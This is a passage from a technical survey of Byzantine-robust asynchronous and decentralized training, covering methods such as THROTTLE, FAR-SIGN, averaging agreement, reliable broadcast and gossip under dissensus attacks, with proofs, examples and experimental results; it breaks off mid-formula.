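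The convergence theorem has no error floor. For a loss with a single valley, the excess loss after T updates is of the order of

$$\frac{D\,\tilde{\sigma}\sqrt{1 + c\,n}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

plus terms that fall as 1/T. D is the width of the region in which the parameters must stay, σ̃ measures the noise, and c is the error coefficient of the weighted rule. Without Byzantine updates c can be zero, and the rate matches the best possible one for asynchronous SGD.

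This result needs strong assumptions. All workers must sample the same data, and the loss must be convex, which rules out neural networks. Delays must not depend on the data, and a worker's longest delay may be at most K times its shortest, with a larger K increasing σ̃. One of the terms that fall as 1/T contains the largest staleness of any worker, averaged over the run. If an adversary held back one worker throughout the run, that average would grow with T and the term would not shrink.

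The assumption about Byzantine updates is also strict, because their share must stay at or below some λ < ½ at every moment, including the start. The first two updates must therefore both be honest, and a Byzantine worker that answers instantly breaks the condition at once. In the flooding example, that worker would soon hold 87% of the weight, and a weighted median would return whatever it sent. With equal weights, it would have one vote in ten. Weighting therefore helps only if the fast workers are honest.

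Dahan and Levy found that weighted rules were consistently more accurate than unweighted ones. However, in their tests, eight of the 17 workers were Byzantine but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates, so weighting reduced the adversary's share of the votes from 47% to 40% or less. If the Byzantine workers had flooded the system with updates, weighting would have increased that share. In tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, ordinary momentum performed about as well as the corrected version, although the proof does not cover ordinary momentum.

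### Standing in for absent clients

Stored vectors can also help when only a few clients report. Suppose a server trains in rounds with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and invites each client to a round with a probability of 10%. Byzantine participants outnumber honest ones in about one round in 13, and no robust rule applied to that round's updates can work. If the server invites each client with a probability of 50%, this happens in about one round in 2,200, but a long run may still include several such rounds.

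Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, have the server keep every client's last momentum vector and aggregate all 25 in every round. The Byzantine share is then always 20%, whoever takes part. If p is the probability of an invitation and α sets the weight of a new gradient, the vectors change as follows:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1 - \alpha p)\,m_i + \begin{cases}\alpha\, g_i & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

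Here every stored vector m<sub>i</sub> shrinks by the same factor in every round, whether or not its client takes part. Ordinary momentum would shrink m<sub>i</sub> by α only when the client takes part. The result would be the same on average, but the size of the stored vector would add to the noise.

Otsuka and colleagues prove that training approaches an error floor of the same order as if every client took part in every round. The floor disappears if one model can fit all honest clients' data. But the proof can require that very few clients are Byzantine. In an example from the paper, with identical data, no noise, α = 1 and a rule of typical quality, the limit at p = 0.1 is one client in 540. A smaller α raises the limit.

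The experiments used 20% Byzantine clients, far beyond that. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1, methods that applied a robust rule only to the clients present collapsed during the first pass over the data. With centred clipping, the new method was the most accurate in most settings, although it did poorly with some other rules.

The theorem requires the server to choose the absent clients at random, so it does not apply when an adversary chooses them by delaying messages. The stored vectors would still limit the damage. Suppose αp is 0.01 and the adversary holds back 15 of the 20 honest clients. After 500 rounds, their vectors have shrunk to less than 1% of their original length. These 15 are a majority of the 25 vectors, so the coordinate-wise median is also close to zero. Training stalls, but the five Byzantine clients cannot steer it. Before the old vectors shrink, however, those vectors can push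 the model in an outdated direction.

### THROTTLE: shrinking repeated updates

*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, by Otsuka and colleagues, presents THROTTLE, which applies updates on arrival and uses the step size to limit flooding. A client's first update in a round has weight 1/n, its second 1/q, its third 1/q², and so on, for some q greater than 1. The round ends when every client has reported at least once. The server then discards all unfinished work and restarts every client from the same model.

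However many updates a client sends, its total weight in a round stays below

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{q^2} + \dots = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}$$

The table shows this cap for 25 clients. The last column concerns the theorem, discussed below, and assumes five Byzantine clients.

| q | Cap on one client's weight | Cap compared with a client that reports once | Error floor is at least of the order of |
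|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.04 | 251 times | 10g² |
| 1.5 | 2.04 | 51 times | 2g² |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26 times | 0.96g² |
| 26 | 0.08 | 2 times | 0.02g² |

The first updates of all 25 clients have a total weight of 1. At q = 1.1, one of the two values in the experiments, a flooding client can therefore have ten times their combined weight. This happens because the reduction applies only to repeated updates, and the second update has a weight of 0.91, 23 times that of the first. A very large q would limit each client to roughly the weight of its first update, but training would then hardly differ from training in rounds.

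The server also limits the length of each update. It shortens any repeated update that exceeds a set length. For first updates, it uses centred clipping around a guess taken from the previous round, because it must process each vector before seeing the others. Any robust rule that works this way needs some such outside information. If 24 workers send a and one sends y, a robust rule must return exactly a, whatever y is. A rule that processes each vector separately and averages the results can do this only if the processed vector is the same for every y, but then it would also return the same answer for every a.

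The theorem puts no limit on the share of Byzantine updates and lets Byzantine clients flood the server. It requires identical data and gradients no longer than g. The main part of its error floor is of the order of

$$\theta\,\frac{f^2 g^2}{(q-1)^2}$$

where θ is the number of rounds divided by the number of effective steps, meaning the total weight of all updates. A round with n clients contains at most 1 + n/(q − 1) effective steps, which gives the lower limits in the table. As with BASGD, a floor of g² or more is no guarantee at all, because the squared gradient can never exceed g². The theorem therefore says nothing useful about the two values in the experiments, 1.1 and 1.5.

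THROTTLE nevertheless did well under flooding. Otsuka and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with five Byzantine clients, out of a total that the paper gives as 25 in its text and 20 in its list of settings. These five sent between 33% and 94% of all updates, either repeating one random vector or generating a new one each time. THROTTLE stayed highly accurate at every rate. It beat BASGD with momentum when the attackers repeated one vector, and it beat μ²-SGD with a geometric median under flooding. The latter method assumes that Byzantine updates are a minority, but under flooding they were usually the majority.

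A probable reason is that honest clients also send repeated updates. In a long round, every active client approaches the same cap, so the Byzantine clients' share of the weight moves towards their share of the clients. The attack would be more dangerous in a round where each honest client reports only once.

THROTTLE did much worse against the Empire attack, the inner-product manipulation from "Fall of Empires", in which Byzantine clients send −6 times the average honest gradient. It reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 96% for BASGD with momentum and 94% for μ²-SGD. Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum and a better length limit to narrow the gap but have not tested this. The length limit may well be part of the problem, because an honest gradient from a batch of 16 images contains a lot of noise, which uses up much of the permitted length. The attackers average many honest gradients,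 which cancels most of the noise, so nearly the whole length of their vector opposes the true gradient.

### What one silent client does to THROTTLE

A THROTTLE round ends only when all n clients have reported. If one never does, the round never ends, and the weights of the other clients' updates shrink towards zero. At q = 1.5, a client's twenty-first update has a weight of 0.0003. The other 24 clients can add a total weight of at most 49, after which the model barely changes, even though gradients keep arriving. A single Byzantine client can therefore stop training by never reporting, and an adversary can do the same by holding back one honest client's messages.

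The theorem still holds in this case because it measures progress in effective steps and does not guarantee that their number keeps growing. THROTTLE could instead end a round after n − f clients have reported, but it would then need a new proof and, like other methods for asynchronous networks, n > 3f.

Otsuka and colleagues tested a slow worker but not a silent one. They made one of 40 honest workers pause for 100 times its computing time after each gradient. It still supplied 1.7% of the updates instead of the usual 2.5%, so it was not very slow compared with the rest. THROTTLE converged almost as well as it did without the slow worker. In the same set of experiments, with no slow worker or attackers, THROTTLE came roughly 20 to 50 times closer to the lowest possible loss than plain asynchronous SGD, mainly because it could use a larger step size.

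### FAR-SIGN: using only the sign

The server can limit each update even more strictly by ignoring its size. *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with the FAR-SIGN method. The server sends a worker a model and a direction, such as along a single parameter. The worker returns one number, its estimate of how fast the loss rises in that direction. It can compute this estimate from a gradient or from the loss measured slightly to either side of the current model.

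For each worker and direction, the server keeps a running average of these numbers. When a new number arrives, the server uses the sign of the stored average to determine which way along that direction should lower the loss, and moves the model a fixed distance that way. It then adds the new number to the average. A false number, however large, can at most reverse such a step.

Using the sign of each number directly would be simpler, but noise would bias the result. Suppose a worker samples from the data points 0, 0, 0 and 10. At x = 2, the gradients are 2, 2, 2 and −8. Three of the four signs are positive and would make the server lower x, although the average gradient is −0.5 and the best x is 2.5. The sign of the running average is usually right once the worker has reported often enough. If all honest workers hold the same data, their signs then agree, and a Byzantine minority cannot outvote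 them.

FAR-SIGN converges to points where the gradient is zero, with no error floor. After T updates, the average gradient length is on the order of 1/T<sup>1/4</sup>, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. This rate is close to the best possible for losses with many valleys. The bound also contains a factor of nm<sup>3/2</sup>, where m is the number of directions per worker. The network in the experiments had 79,510 parameters, so m<sup>3/2</sup> is about 22 million if every parameter is a direction.

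The theorems restrict timing in two ways, although Paul and colleagues describe the method as fully asynchronous. First, the staleness of all updates in a run must stay below a single random number whose square has a finite average. The designer need not know this number, but it gives every run a finite limit on staleness, much like the unknown limit on delay in a partially synchronous network. An adversary that holds back successive messages for 10, 100, 1,000 updates and so on will eventually exceed any such limit.

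Second, every worker must be equally likely to send the next number, which rules out flooding. Paul and colleagues suggest dividing a worker's step length by its probability of reporting next. A worker that reports ten times as often would then take steps a tenth as long and gain no extra influence. But the server would have to know these probabilities, and a Byzantine worker can change how often it reports at any time.

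In the experiments, 12 of 51 workers were Byzantine and the task was to recognise handwritten digits. FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, depending on the attack, while the fastest of six buffered methods with robust rules took 205 to 266 seconds. For the same number of loss measurements, the accuracies were similar. Most of the time saved came from doing less computation, since FAR-SIGN changed 64 parameters per update while the other methods reconstructed and aggregated whole gradients. Paul and colleagues imposed no delays and picked workers at random, one at a time. Each worker used the current model, so the experiments didn't test stale updates or flooding.

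## Training without a server: averaging agreement among peers

The asynchronous methods in the last two sections rely on an honest server that keeps the only official copy of the model. Without a server, each honest node has to aggregate updates itself, and equivocation or delays can make two nodes receive different updates. The honest nodes' models may then drift so far apart that a gradient computed on one is useless for another.

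Earlier methods without a server assumed similar data across nodes, a convex loss or a weaker adversary. El-Mhamdi and colleagues dropped all three assumptions and allowed unbounded delays, but assumed that every node can message every other. Their method builds on approximate agreement, the weaker goal to which the impossibility theorem of 1985 does not apply.

### Approximate agreement and the convex hull

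Dolev, Lynch and colleagues introduced approximate agreement in 1986. Each node starts with a number, and the honest nodes must satisfy three conditions.

- Agreement: their outputs differ by at most a chosen ε.
- Validity: every output lies between the smallest and the largest honest input.
- Termination: every honest node finishes.

If three honest sensors read 20, 21 and 22 degrees, then for ε = 0.2 they may output 20.9, 21 and 21.1, but they may not all output 25. According to *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023), the first algorithms tolerated fewer Byzantine nodes than the theoretical limit of just under a third. Abraham, Amit and Dolev reached that limit for asynchronous networks in 2004.

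In 2013, Mendes and Herlihy, and separately Vaidya and Garg, extended the problem to vectors. Their validity condition requires every output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them (a line segment for two points, a triangle for three).

This condition requires more nodes as the number of dimensions d grows. Suppose four nodes hold vectors at the corners of a tetrahedron, and one of them may be Byzantine. If the node at the top corner is Byzantine, the output must lie on the face formed by the other three. The same argument applies to each corner, and the honest nodes cannot tell which node is Byzantine, so the output would have to lie on all four faces at once, which is impossible. In d dimensions, d + 1 nodes can hold the corners of a similar shape, so tolerating even one Byzantine node requires at least d + 2 nodes.

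In a synchronous network, a valid output exists whenever n > (d + 1)f. Any group of n − f nodes might be the honest ones, so a valid output must lie in the convex hull of every such group's vectors. By Helly's theorem, all these hulls share a point if every d + 1 of them do. Any d + 1 groups leave out at most (d + 1)f nodes in total, so if n is larger than that, some node belongs to all of them and its vector lies in all their hulls. In an asynchronous network, up to f more vectors may be missing, which raises the requirement to n > (d + 2)f. ResNet-50, an image network, has about 23 million parameters, so tolerating one Byzantine node would take more than 23 million nodes.

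Nodes can avoid this requirement by agreeing on each parameter separately, but their output may then leave the hull. If the honest vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which lies within the honest range in every coordinate but outside the triangle formed by the three vectors.

### Averaging agreement

Training needs an output near the average honest gradient, not necessarily one in the convex hull of the honest gradients. An output in the hull can be far from the average. If nine honest nodes hold 0 and a tenth holds 10, the average is 1, but an output of 10 still lies in the hull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the hull requirement and pose a different problem, *averaging agreement*, defined in terms of the average.

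Let x be the honest nodes' starting vectors and y their outputs. Bars denote averages over honest nodes, and Δ is the diameter, the largest distance between two honest nodes' vectors. An algorithm solves averaging agreement with constant C if, for every whole number N that the nodes may choose,

$$\Delta(y) \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\bar{y} - \bar{x}\| \le C\,\Delta(x)$$

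For randomised algorithms, the squared versions of both inequalities must hold on average.

If three honest nodes hold 2, 4 and 9, their average is 5 and their diameter is 7. With C = 0.5 and N = 3, the outputs may differ by at most 7/8, and their average must lie between 1.5 and 8.5. A larger N brings the outputs closer to one another but not to 5, because C does not depend on N.

Any point in the convex hull is within Δ(x) of the average, so an algorithm that keeps its outputs in the hull and halves the diameter often enough solves averaging agreement with C = 1. Averaging agreement also allows outputs outside the hull, so the required number of nodes no longer depends on the dimension.

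### Training step by step

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' training algorithm, LEARN, uses any solution to averaging agreement as a building block. A number δ sets the desired accuracy.

1. All nodes start from the same random parameters, which they generate from a shared seed.
2. In iteration t, each node computes a gradient on its own model and data. The batch grows over time, up to the order of 1/δ² examples.
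3. The nodes run averaging agreement on their gradients, with N equal to log₂ t rounded up. This makes the diameter of the gradients at least t times smaller.
4. Each node takes a step along its own output, with a step size of δ/(12L), where L limits how quickly gradients change with the model.
5. The nodes run averaging agreement on their models with N = 1, which at least halves the diameter.
6. After a number of iterations of the order of 1/δ³, the shared seed selects one iteration at random, and every node returns its model from that iteration.

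Step 5 is necessary because small differences add up. After step 3, the nodes' gradients in iteration t may still differ by 1/t of their original diameter. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the models could drift arbitrarily far apart. With the halving in step 5, the distance between them shrinks roughly as 1/t.

Let θ̄ be the average of the returned models and ℒ the average honest loss. The theorem guarantees that the squared diameter of the models is at most δ² on average, and that

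$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar\theta)\|^2 \le (1+\delta)^2\, C^2 K^2$$

K, the measure of heterogeneity, is the largest difference between any two honest nodes' true gradients on the same model. In the one-parameter model used throughout, K is the largest distance between any two honest nodes' data points.

The proof follows the average of the honest models. In each iteration, it moves almost as exact gradient descent would, with four sources of error:

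- Gradients contain sampling noise, which larger batches reduce.
- Nodes compute gradients on slightly different models, but the models converge.
- Agreement on the models can shift their average by C times their diameter, which also shrinks.
- Agreement on the gradients can shift their average by C times their diameter. This error remains, because honest gradients can differ by K even on identical models.

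The last error produces the floor of C²K². If all nodes sample the same data, K is zero and the floor disappears. For that case, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a shorter algorithm that skips step 3 and makes the squared gradient as small as desired.

The theorem gives a guarantee only if K, the largest difference over all possible models, is finite. In the earlier straight-line example, one worker's gradient is x and another's is always 0, so K is infinite. The nodes also need upper limits on K, L, the noise and the starting loss to calculate how long to train.

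If an honest node trained alone until its own gradient reached zero, the honest nodes' average gradient at that point would be shorter than K. A guarantee with C ≥ 1 therefore does not ensure a smaller average gradient than one honest node could reach with its own data, although nodes that train alone do not end up with the same model.

### Why learning is as hard as agreement

The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose someone has an algorithm for Byzantine learning and wants to solve averaging agreement for the vectors x₁, x₂ and so on. Node j can use the loss

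$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta - x_j\|^2$$

whose gradient is θ − x<sub>j</sub>. Two nodes' gradients differ by exactly the difference between their vectors, so K equals Δ(x). The gradient of the average loss is θ̄ − x̄. A guarantee that this gradient is at most (1 + δ)CK therefore means that θ̄ is within (1 + δ)CΔ(x) of the average vector. The nodes can also choose δ small enough to make their models agree as closely as they need.

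The one-parameter model has this loss, and training it means finding the mean of the data points. If no algorithm can find that mean accurately among Byzantine peers, no algorithm can guarantee better results for learning in general. Researchers can therefore derive limits on learning without analysing gradients.

### What no asynchronous algorithm can do

If all honest nodes start with the same vector v, the diameter is zero, so both conditions require every honest node to output v. A node must therefore output v whenever the messages it has received are consistent with every honest node holding v.

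First, averaging agreement is impossible if n ≤ 3f. In the earlier example with three groups of three nodes, P holds 0 and R holds 1. The Byzantine group Q acts as if it holds 0 when communicating with P and 1 when communicating with R, while the adversary delays all messages between P and R. The nodes in P must then output 0 and those in R must output 1, so the diameter never shrinks.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this limit by letting the Byzantine nodes dictate an arbitrary output to everyone. Unlike the argument with three groups, their proof requires honest nodes to distrust even their own vectors.

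The second limit concerns accuracy. If each node waits for q messages, no asynchronous algorithm can achieve a constant below

$$\frac{h + 2f - q}{h}$$

If n = 10 and f = 1, then h = 9 and a node can wait for at most nine messages. The lower bound is (9 + 2 − 9)/9 = 2/9, or about 0.22. Waiting for eight messages raises the bound to 1/3.

To see why, suppose seven honest nodes hold 0, two hold 10, and the Byzantine node behaves like an honest node that holds 0. The adversary delays all messages from one of the nodes that hold 10. The seven nodes with 0 each receive 0 eight times and 10 once. The single 10 might come from the Byzantine node, so they must output 0, and the other two honest nodes must end up close to them. But the honest average is 20/9, two-ninths of the diameter away from 0.

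Two honest nodes have lost their influence, one because it was slow and the other because it looked Byzantine. If the ten nodes trained the one-parameter model on these data points, the result would be close to 0 instead of 2.2, however long they trained. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out unusual vectors may discard minorities with very different views, and leave this trade-off to future research. They also note that the limits for asynchronous learning still apply even with a trusted server.

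### Minimum-diameter averaging

The first of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' two algorithms aims for a small C. In each exchange, a node does the following.

1. It sends its vector to all other nodes and waits for q vectors.
2. Among these, it finds the q − f vectors with the smallest diameter.
3. It adopts their average as its new vector.

At least one group of q − f received vectors is entirely honest, so the selected group's diameter is at most Δ, the honest diameter. A Byzantine vector can be in that group only if it is within Δ of the group's honest vectors.

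Two honest nodes may select different groups. Suppose they wait for q = n − f vectors, so that each group contains n − 2f. If n > 6f, the groups have an honest vector in common, so any vector in one is within 2Δ of any vector in the other. The f Byzantine vectors in each group can therefore make the two sums differ by up to 2fΔ. Up to 2f honest vectors may appear in only one group, which adds another 2fΔ. After dividing by the size of a group, the new distance between the nodes is at most

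$$\frac{4f}{n-2f}\,\Delta$$

This is smaller than Δ exactly when n > 6f. With f = 1, each exchange reduces the diameter to at most 80% of its previous value with seven nodes, 50% with ten and 4% with a hundred.

With six nodes, one of them Byzantine, the algorithm can fail. Suppose the honest nodes hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The adversary delays one of the 1s on its way to the two nodes at −1, and the Byzantine node sends them −1.99. They receive −1.99, −1, −1, 0 and 1 and must drop one value. Dropping the 1 leaves a diameter of 1.99, while dropping the −1.99 leaves a diameter of 2, so they drop the honest 1 and keep the false value. The remaining values average −0.9975, so the two nodes hardly move. The adversary does the same on the other side, and can slow convergence arbitrarily by choosing false values closer to −2 and 2.

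The algorithm does not need to prevent equivocation, because the proof allows a Byzantine node to send each recipient a different vector. But it is slow to run. With 100 nodes and f = 10, each node would have to compare nearly six trillion groups of 80 vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a faster variant for nodes that trust their own data, in which a node drops the f vectors farthest from its own and averages the rest. This takes time proportional to the number of vectors, but requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

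### How reliable broadcast and witnesses stop equivocation

The second algorithm tolerates more Byzantine nodes, but it requires each of them to commit to a single vector. The nodes therefore send their vectors to everyone using *reliable broadcast*, which Bracha described in 1987.

1. The sender sends the vector to all nodes.
2. Each node repeats to everyone the first vector it receives from that sender.
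3. A node that has received the same vector from more than (n + f)/2 nodes announces that it is ready to accept it. A node that has received f + 1 such announcements makes the announcement too.
4. A node accepts the vector once it has received 2f + 1 announcements.

Suppose A, B and C are honest and D is Byzantine. D sends 0 to A and 10 to B and C. A vector now needs repetitions from three nodes to be accepted. B, C and D can repeat 10, but only A and D can repeat 0. If D cooperates, A accepts 10 like B and C. Otherwise, no honest node accepts anything from D. In general, any two groups of more than (n + f)/2 nodes share at least one honest node, which repeats only one vector per sender, so two different vectors from the same sender cannot both be accepted.

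The announcements prevent honest nodes from reaching different outcomes. If one honest node accepts a vector, at least f + 1 honest nodes have announced it. Their announcements eventually reach everyone, so all honest nodes announce the vector and accept it too. D can still choose a false vector, but it has to be the same one for everybody.

Even with reliable broadcast, honest nodes may use different sets of vectors, because each stops waiting at a different moment. With ten nodes and f = 3, two nodes that each wait for seven vectors may have only four in common. Abraham, Amit and Dolev solved this with *witnesses*. Once a node has accepted n − f vectors, it sends everyone a list of their senders. Another node counts it as a witness after accepting the vectors from every sender on that list, and continues only when it has n − f witnesses. Any two honest nodes then share at least n − 2f witnesses,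 and at least one of these is honest if n > 3f. That witness sent both nodes the same list, so they have at least n − f vectors in common. In the example, the minimum overlap rises from four vectors to seven.

### Trimmed mean over reliable broadcast

With these tools, each node can use the trimmed mean. Every value that remains after trimming lies within the honest range, because at most f false values can be too high and at most f too low. Any two nodes keep enough values in common that each exchange reduces the honest range in every coordinate to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size. With ten nodes, this is 1/8 for f = 1 and 3/4 for f = 3. The method works for any n ≥ 3f + 1, and the first limit shows that no method can work with fewer nodes.

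The guarantee on accuracy is weaker. With a single parameter, C is at most 2f/h, which equals the lower bound. With many parameters, a different pair of honest nodes may be furthest apart in each coordinate, and the errors in all coordinates add up, so the proof gives C = 4f/√h. The table compares the guarantees for nodes that wait for all h messages they can safely expect.

| n | f | Lowest possible C | Minimum-diameter averaging | Trimmed mean |
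|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.22 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.86 | no guarantee | 4.54 |

Minimum-diameter averaging comes within a factor of about 1.5 of the lower bound when few nodes are Byzantine. The trimmed mean's guarantee worsens as the network grows at a fixed Byzantine share. Its error bound falls below 1 only if the number of honest nodes exceeds 16f², where f is the number of Byzantine nodes. With f = 10, that requires more than 1,600 honest nodes. The proofs give only upper bounds, so the trimmed mean may do better in practice. Still, tolerating almost a third of Byzantine nodes is less useful than it seems if the guarantee is weaker than what one honest node could achieve alone.

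### The price of asynchrony

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also state how many nodes their algorithms need in a synchronous network.

| Algorithm | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Byzantine nodes tolerated among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 4f + 1 | n ≥ 6f + 1 | 24 if synchronous, 16 if asynchronous |
| Trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 49 if synchronous, 33 if asynchronous |

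Asynchrony thus reduces the tolerance by about a third in both cases. It also doubles the lowest possible C from f/h to 2f/h, because the adversary can silence f honest nodes by delaying their messages, in addition to making another f look Byzantine as it can in a synchronous network.

The 2f + 1 figure probably depends on signatures that nodes can forward to prove what a sender sent. In *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, Milentijević and Schmid (2026) assume unauthenticated channels and describe n > 3f as optimal even for synchronous networks.

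### Measured slowdowns

Agreement takes more exchanges than plain averaging among peers, which needs only one. With ten nodes and f = 1, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' formula for minimum-diameter averaging gives 14 exchanges for the gradients and two for the models in iteration 1,000. With seven nodes, it gives 35 for the gradients and four for the models. If all nodes have the same kind of data, the shorter algorithm needs only the model exchanges, two with ten nodes and four with seven.

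El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared their algorithms with plain averaging by measuring updates per second on image-recognition tasks. They used ten machines in one cluster and trained neural networks ranging in size from a few thousand parameters to ResNet-50.

| Algorithm | Version for identical data | Version for different data |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | at most 1.7 times slower | almost triple that slowdown |
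| Trimmed mean over reliable broadcast | slightly more than 10 times slower | twice that slowdown |

The trimmed mean needs fewer exchanges, but each one requires much more communication because of reliable broadcast and witnesses. The slowdown was larger for small networks, because plain averaging left much of their bandwidth unused, while the many rounds of agreement congested the connection. In a separate test with seven machines, all versions learned about as much per pass over the data as plain averaging, though the versions for identical data did better than the others.

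All these tests used f = 1, so they give little evidence of the overhead when f is near its limits, where each exchange brings the nodes only slightly closer together and minimum-diameter averaging has far more groups to compare. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reported the speed of the fastest node in each experiment. They describe no attack, so the tests measured how much the protection slows training but not how well it works.

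### Agreement algorithms since 2021

Later researchers have looked for other ways to avoid the dependence on dimension. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) achieves n ≥ 3f + 1 in any dimension if nodes can check whether an input is valid. The result is difficult to apply to gradients because a node cannot tell whether a vector is the correct gradient of data it has never seen.

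Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, show that minimum-diameter averaging can fail to converge if nodes replace the average with the geometric median. Suppose two of eight nodes are Byzantine, three honest nodes hold 0, and the other three hold 10. One Byzantine node sends 0 only to the nodes at 0, and the other sends 10 only to the nodes at 10. A node at 0 then has four 0s and three 10s. Any six of the values have a diameter of 10, so it may select four 0s and two 10s, whose median is 0. The nodes at 10 can likewise stay at 10, and this can continue forever. Reliable broadcast does not help, because neither Byzantine node sends conflicting vectors. With averages, the two groups would move to 3.3 and 6.7 after one exchange.

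Cambus and colleagues instead have each node compute the geometric median of every group of n − f received vectors and draw the smallest box around these medians. The node draws a second box around the received values that remain after trimming, then moves to the midpoint of the boxes' overlap. Each round halves the longest side of the box around the honest vectors. The method works in synchronous networks when fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine. In tests with ten clients, one of them Byzantine, it reached over 78% accuracy in every setting. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, since the permitted error grows with the number of parameters d as 2√d, or about 560 for a network with 80,000 parameters.

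Two algorithms from September 2026 use balls instead of boxes. Melnyk's algorithm keeps the outputs in the convex hull and converges faster. Each node finds the region shared by the hulls of all groups that might be honest, then moves to the centre of the smallest ball around it. Reducing the spread a thousandfold takes about 20 rounds, compared with about 104 for the best earlier method. But the algorithm still needs n > (d + 2)f in an asynchronous network, so it suits robots agreeing on a position, where d is small, but not neural networks.

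Milentijević and Schmid drop the convex hull requirement and only require outputs to stay close to the smallest ball that contains all honest inputs. In the tetrahedron example, the four faces have no point in common, but the smallest ball around any three corners contains the centre of the tetrahedron, so the centre is an acceptable output whichever node is Byzantine. With more nodes and dimensions, the balls may have no common point, so the algorithm enlarges them. Milentijević and Schmid prove that if every three balls in a finite collection share a point, multiplying each radius by √(3/2), or about 1.22, gives them all a common point in any number of dimensions.

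The resulting algorithm needs n > 3f in a synchronous network and n > 4f in an asynchronous one. In the asynchronous case, outputs stay within 6.3 times the radius of the honest ball, measured from its centre. Milentijević and Schmid derive an equivalent figure of 11 for minimum-diameter averaging. They list that algorithm as requiring n > 7f instead of n > 6f, but this is consistent with El-Mhamdi and colleagues' analysis. At n = 7f, each exchange reduces the diameter to 80% of its previous value, which is the rate that Milentijević and Schmid quote. Between 6f and 7f, the algorithm still converges, but more slowly.

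For learning, the new guarantee is most useful when the share of Byzantine nodes is intermediate. An output within 6.3 radii of the centre is at most 7.3 radii from the honest average, so C is about 5.2. With 100 nodes and f = 24, minimum-diameter averaging has no asynchronous guarantee, and the trimmed mean has a C of 11. When minimum-diameter averaging applies, its C can be far smaller, because it follows the average, while the ball depends only on the outermost honest vectors. The ball algorithm is also slow, because in the asynchronous case the radius is proven to shrink by only about 3% per round. Halving it can take 22 rounds, and in each round a node must consider every group of vectors that might be honest.

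## Training when each node hears only a few others

Averaging agreement works only if every node can message every other. In a sensor network or a large group of home computers, a node may have just a few neighbours. It can then train by gossip, taking weighted averages with its neighbours, as Lian and colleagues do. Information from distant nodes' data reaches it only through those neighbours, and false vectors spread the same way.

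On such a graph, the positions of the Byzantine nodes matter more than their number. One Byzantine node linked to everyone can influence every honest node directly, while a hundred whose only honest neighbour is the same node can directly influence only that node. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) therefore measures the adversary's strength by δ<sub>max</sub>, the largest total weight that any honest node gives to its Byzantine neighbours. In a standard weighting scheme, two neighbours with d<sub>i</sub> and d<sub>j</sub> links give each other the weight 1/(max(d<sub>i</sub>, d<sub>j</sub>) + 1). An honest node with nine neighbours therefore never gives any of them a weight above 1/10, even if a Byzantine neighbour lies about its number of links.

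### How well the honest nodes stay connected

The honest subgraph is what remains after removing all Byzantine nodes and their links. If it splits into two pieces, the pieces can communicate only through Byzantine nodes, and no method can train reliably on all the honest data. Even a connected subgraph can be fragile. Suppose ten honest nodes form two groups of five, A and B. Each node is linked to the rest of its group, and a single link joins node a in A to node b in B. The table compares this graph with one in which all ten nodes are linked to one another.

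| Measure | Meaning | One link | All links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral gap γ | A round of plain gossip multiplies the honest models' distance from their average by at most 1 − γ | 0.05 | 1 |
| Algebraic connectivity μ₂ | The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each link | 0.30 | 10 |
| r-robustness | Of any two separate sets of nodes, at least one contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its set | r = 1 | r = 5 |

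With a spectral gap of 0.05, halving the disagreement between the groups takes about 14 rounds.

The last measure comes from resilient consensus, the study of how nodes on a graph can agree despite attackers. In its usual method, a node discards up to f values above its own and up to f below, then averages the rest. Suppose A's nodes hold 0, B's nodes hold 10, and f = 1. Node a discards the 10 from b because it is the only value above its own, and b likewise discards the 0 from a, so the groups never agree, even if nobody attacks. Dibaji and Ishii (2017), in *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks*, note that r-robustness is also hard to compute because its definition covers every pair of sets.

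### A Byzantine node beside the only link

If a Byzantine node V joins with links to a and b, and the nodes use plain gossip, V can send −10 to a and 20 to b. At a, the −10 offsets the 10 from b, so a stays at 0. At b, the 20 offsets the 0 from a, so b stays at 10. V can repeat this in every round.

He and colleagues call this the *dissensus* attack. In general, a Byzantine neighbour of node i sends

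$$x_i - \varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} W_{ik}(x_k - x_i)}{\sum_{j\ \text{Byzantine}} W_{ij}}$$

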